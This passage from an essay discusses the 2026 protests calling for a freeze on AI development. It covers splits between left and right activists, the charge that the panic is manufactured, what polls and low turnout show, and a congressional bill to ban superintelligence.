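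Advocates also disagree about whether a freeze should be national or international. Irreplaceable invokes the nuclear freeze rally of 1982, but that freeze would have bound both superpowers. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) describes the walkout's demand as a national freeze. Davis's objection about China applies directly to that demand, and MIRI thinks a ban in one country would not prevent extinction. An advocate who agrees with MIRI has an honest reason to skip the walkout, although Stop the AI Race evidently decided that the disagreement could be settled later.

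Conservatives also protested about AI. Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* describes a bus tour by Humans First, which began as an alliance of left and right and later became a conservative group. Its chair, Amy Kremer, helped organise the Tea Party. The bus covered more than 8,000 miles in five weeks and finished in San Francisco, where activists from Trump's political movement protested outside the big technology companies. They wanted local communities to have a say in where companies build data centres, and one of Kremer's advisers said they were not against AI itself.

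Both left and right have campaigns against the industry, which should ease the old worry that one party would adopt the cause and the other would reject it by reflex. But data centres are the main thing they agree on. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO* reports that one flag in New York read "FREEZE AI: END ICE, END WAR", and it is hard to imagine Kremer's supporters marching behind it. ICE is the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, and people who agree about superintelligence can disagree bitterly about that. Advocates who want a treaty to survive a change of government have good reason to keep such slogans out of their own marches.

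### The charge that the panic is manufactured

Eastman (2026) dismissed the September protests in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, an article for the conservative site Legal Insurrection. She put the word "protests" in quotation marks and called the San Francisco marchers a small but vocal contingent.

She is right that these events need organisers, if only to print the T-shirts. Irreplaceable advertises jobs on its website, and several of its partners are professional campaigning organisations. But people at a carefully organised protest can still be sincere. The marchers in Washington in 1963 carried printed placards, and nobody now doubts that they cared about civil rights.

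A more serious version of the charge is that someone with a hidden interest is paying people to spread fear. AI companies are most often suspected, because they might want regulations that only large firms can afford to follow. That would be an odd reason to fund these protests, whose organisers want the companies to stop developing new systems. Anyone making the charge should show where the money comes from, and organisers who want to refute it could publish a list of their donors.

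Irreplaceable's page partly answers the charge that the panic is manufactured, because it quotes warnings from people inside the companies instead of making the case in its own words. That answer depends on the insiders being sincere, so a sceptic still has to decide whether Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. The low turnout is a simpler reason to doubt the charge, since only 150 people joined the street protest in San Francisco.

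### Agreement and attendance

David Green, one of the Boston organisers, told Boston 25 News that polls show people growing more concerned about AI and that politicians should listen. Around the time of the walkout, UA.News reported, citing France 24, that 71% of Americans believe AI will lead to job losses. UA.News does not give the poll question, so it is unclear whether people expected a few losses or many. France 24 also said that a significant share of Americans support a moratorium, but UA.News gives no number.

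A person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still want more AI, so the 71% do not all support a freeze, let alone fear extinction. To measure support for what the advocates want, a pollster would have to ask about a ban on superintelligence and mention the costs. People will answer "Should the government make sure AI is safe before companies build it?" very differently from "Should the United States stop if China does not?"

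The 71% figure is still useful for judging how much staying at home proves. It represents about 190 million American adults. Even if 100,000 people had joined the walkout, all of them worried about jobs, they would have been only one in 1,900 of those who expect losses. Few people would conclude that the rest were lying to the pollster. They had work that day, had never heard of the walkout, or thought it would not help.

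A sceptic can answer that people who fear extinction should be much readier to protest than people who fear unemployment, because extinction is far worse. They may be, but even if they were 100 times as ready, only about one in 19 would have turned out, so one person's absence would still be very weak evidence of what she believes.

### What officials did meanwhile

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. This was five days before Coxon resigned and two weeks before the Dreamforce rally, so none of the autumn's events can explain it. Earlier protests might have influenced them, but nothing Irreplaceable quotes from the announcement suggests this. In the announcement, Sanders said it was irresponsible for society to let the companies make their products even more advanced.

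Casar called for an end to the "AI arms race" at the Pro-Human Assembly, which Common Dreams covered on 15 September in *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). His bill gives protesters a specific measure to ask their representatives to vote for, as the civil rights bill did in 1963, but it is much less likely to pass than that bill was. Scripps News described Congress that month as unwilling to rein in the technology, and the Trump administration as working to undermine state AI laws.

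A few politicians responded to the insiders. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, Senator Chris Murphy told people that if they read anything that day, they should "read this", almost certainly meaning the thread. He also described a race to build "a death machine".

In New York, state senator Aber Kavas spoke out during the protest over Anthropic's shares, but according to UA.News, she complained that investment in AI comes at the expense of investment in people.

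By late November the head of Meta was saying that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked "how many more of the engineers and scientists" at leading AI companies would have to give a warning before Congress regulated the companies. She cited insiders' warnings rather than the size of protests. If other members of Congress think as she does, a researcher's resignation may influence them more than another few hundred protesters would, though Kokotajlo has shown that the same person can both resign and protest.
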